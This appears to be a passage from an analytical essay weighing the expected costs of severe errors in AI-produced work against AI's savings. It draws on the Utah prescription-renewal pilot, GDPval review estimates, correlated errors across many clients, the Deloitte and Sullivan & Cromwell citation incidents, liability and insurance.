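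The early results are good but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, when a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, but the office says it is too early for firm conclusions. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions, and agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review, so the second physician seems to have sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disagreements.

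The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, arguing that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. A three-month safety record can't rule out this harm, because it takes longer to appear and nobody would report it as an incident.

The state's reply, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), examines whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record, using the information US clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription as the baseline. This is the right comparison for estimating p, because the AI has added no risk if a busy doctor would have approved the same outdated drug without looking at the record.

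### Reviewing without a second deliverable

A GDPval grader can find errors by comparing the AI's deliverable with the professional's. But a manager reviewing an AI forecast at work has no accountant's version to compare it with, because the company used the AI to avoid paying for one.

Reviewers may therefore catch fewer errors in ordinary use than in a blind comparison. Suppose 1% of the AI deliverables that reach a reviewer contain a severe error, and reviewers catch 60% of these errors when they have a second deliverable to compare but only 40% when they don't. Without the second deliverable, the share of deliverables with an uncaught severe error would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%. If each uncaught error costs $50,000, that increase adds an average of $100 per deliverable, nearly twice GPT-5's estimated saving.

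The $86 review cost has the same weakness. Patwardhan and colleagues based it on how long graders took to compare deliverables. A manager has less to read but has to redo more of the calculations to reach the same confidence. A review that is equally good at finding errors could cost more or less than $86.

A company could restore the comparison by asking for a second version. Having a human write it would cost another $361 and eliminate the saving. A second AI version costs very little, but it won't expose a mistake that appears in both. Using another company's model would help with some of these mistakes, such as the tax deadline that Astra left out and Opus included.

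### The same error for many clients

If a widely used AI model gets a tax rule wrong, the mistake can affect everyone who asks it about that rule, whereas the same mistake by an accountant affects that accountant's clients.

Suppose 10,000 shops each order a forecast, and each forecast has a 0.5% chance of containing a severe error. The expected number of errors is 50. If the errors are independent, as they roughly would be with 10,000 different accountants, the actual number will nearly always be between 36 and 64. At the other extreme, there could be a 1-in-200 chance that a single flaw causes a severe error in all 10,000 forecasts, and no errors otherwise. The expected number of errors is still 50, and if each error costs the same, the expected loss is also the same in both cases.

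Ten thousand simultaneous errors could do more harm than 10,000 separate ones. If every shop in a town underestimates its tax bill in the same month, they will all need a loan at once, and the bank may not be able to lend to them all. An average doesn't reflect this, so a cautious user might use a higher L for errors that can recur.

Shared errors also weaken the evidence from tests. The 1.4% limit assumes that each of the 220 tasks is an independent chance to see a failure. A flaw that appears only when a tax rule changes next April won't show up in this year's tasks, no matter how many are tested.

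However, shared errors are easier to correct. Once someone discovers that a model leaves out a particular deadline, users can check their old letters for that omission, and the developer can fix the model for everyone. If ten thousand accountants each made a different mistake, they would have to find each one separately.

### Errors that passed professional review

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte completed a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the IT system behind a welfare programme. Near the end of the project, staff used AI tools to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case, both seemingly low-risk clerical tasks.

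In August, the *Australian Financial Review* newspaper asked Deloitte about four academic sources that appeared to be wrong. Deloitte (2025) then told the government that staff had reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. A second review found more. Paoli (2025) reports that the errors included references to nonexistent research papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

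Deloitte's chief executive apologised in an October letter, which took responsibility for not following appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025). The firm refunded over A$97,000 (about US$63,000) of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists further corrections to the corrected report in February 2026, though it does not attribute them to AI.

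The refund gives a rough idea of L for an embarrassing but harmless kind of error. If a severe error costs US$63,000, raising its probability by about 0.35 percentage points cancels even the $220 saving. The comparison is inexact because a six-month consulting project puts more money at risk than a seven-hour GDPval task.

Lawyers have had similar failures. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for filing an emergency motion with inaccurate AI-generated citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion also misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code and that the opposing lawyers raised the errors.

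Sullivan & Cromwell had rules meant to prevent such filing errors. According to *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026), the firm told the judge that staff had not followed its policies on using AI and that a secondary review had also failed. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the standard review missed the errors before filing.

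Mukunda also cites a database of similar incidents that grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many entries involve small firms or people representing themselves, so they are weak evidence about professional review. The database also can't be used to estimate p, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared correctly with AI. Its growth may come partly from wider use of AI and partly from judges and opponents checking more often.

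These cases mostly came to light because an outsider had a reason to check. Opposing lawyers benefit from finding a false citation, and journalists can report one. Nobody outside the business has a similar reason to check a forecast for a chain of shops. An invented citation is also one of the easiest errors to confirm, because a reader only has to look it up. Reviewers who let these through would probably also miss a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet. But both firms admitted that staff hadn't followed their procedures, so the cases don't show how well a careful review would have worked.

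### Who pays for a severe error

The person who saves money by using AI may not be the person who bears the loss from its errors. If an accounting firm saves $54 on a forecast and the client loses a shop because of an error in it, the firm has little financial reason to check more carefully unless the client can recover the money from the firm.

Contracts and law can shift this cost in either direction. Deloitte notes in its letter that an approved professional standards scheme limits its liability, so a client might have to bear part of a large enough loss. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Nolla therefore has a financial reason to keep severe errors rare, even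 in the third stage, when physicians check only a sample.

Insurance can turn an uncertain loss into a regular expense. If p is 0.5% and a severe error costs $10,800, a fair premium would be $54 per job before the insurer's costs and profit. That premium would use up GPT-5's entire saving. A company that can't buy insurance for less than it saves has a good reason to keep using the accountant, if the insurer's estimate is sound.

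But insurers need past claims to estimate p and L, and a new model has none. Insurers also depend on claims being mostly independent. In the example with 10,000 shops, an insurer with enough money for 100 claims would almost certainly be safe if the errors were independent, but couldn't pay if one flaw ruined every forecast. The insurer could exclude AI errors, cap the total it pays for any single flaw, or charge much more than the expected loss. Each option leaves the company or its clients with part of the cost.

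### When average quality is the better guide

For a lot of work, even the worst errors hardly matter. If the worst mistake in an internal slide deck costs $100 to fix, raising the chance of it by 2 percentage points adds only $2 to the expected cost. A manager choosing between AI systems for this work should pick the one that does it best on average. The same goes for work that is easy to reverse, such as a draft that colleagues will revise before anyone acts on it.

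The GDPval formula may understate the saving on such work. It assumes that a professional redoes every deliverable that fails to win, but experts rated only about 18% of all GPT-5 deliverables as both losing and unfit for use. If a manager accepted the rest, the saving would rise from $54 to about $210. The formula also includes the cost of reviewing the AI's work but not the professional's. If every human deliverable also needed an $86 review, including those that replaced rejected AI work, this change alone would raise the saving from $54 to about $88.

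The same reasoning can favour AI for dangerous work, because using AI can lower the chance of a severe error, making p negative. In the studies of accountants and law professors, people often did worse than the AI. If using AI lowered the chance of a $100,000 error by 0.5 percentage points, it would prevent an average loss of $500 per job. That is more than the professional's fee, so the AI would be worth using even if it cost more than the professional.

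The alternative to AI may also be no professional at all. ASCO AI in Oncology quotes Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, as saying AI will matter most when it helps people get care they otherwise wouldn't receive. Wenus has a commercial interest, but the point is sound. In the medical cases that Wu and colleagues studied, doing nothing could have caused severe harm more often than following any of the AI systems they tested.

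A company can also spend more on review where errors are expensive. If a second $86 review halved the chance of a severe error from 0.5% to 0.25%, it would pay for itself when such an error cost more than $34,400. Anna's $37,500 tax bill would just justify the second review, but an error in an internal slide deck would not.
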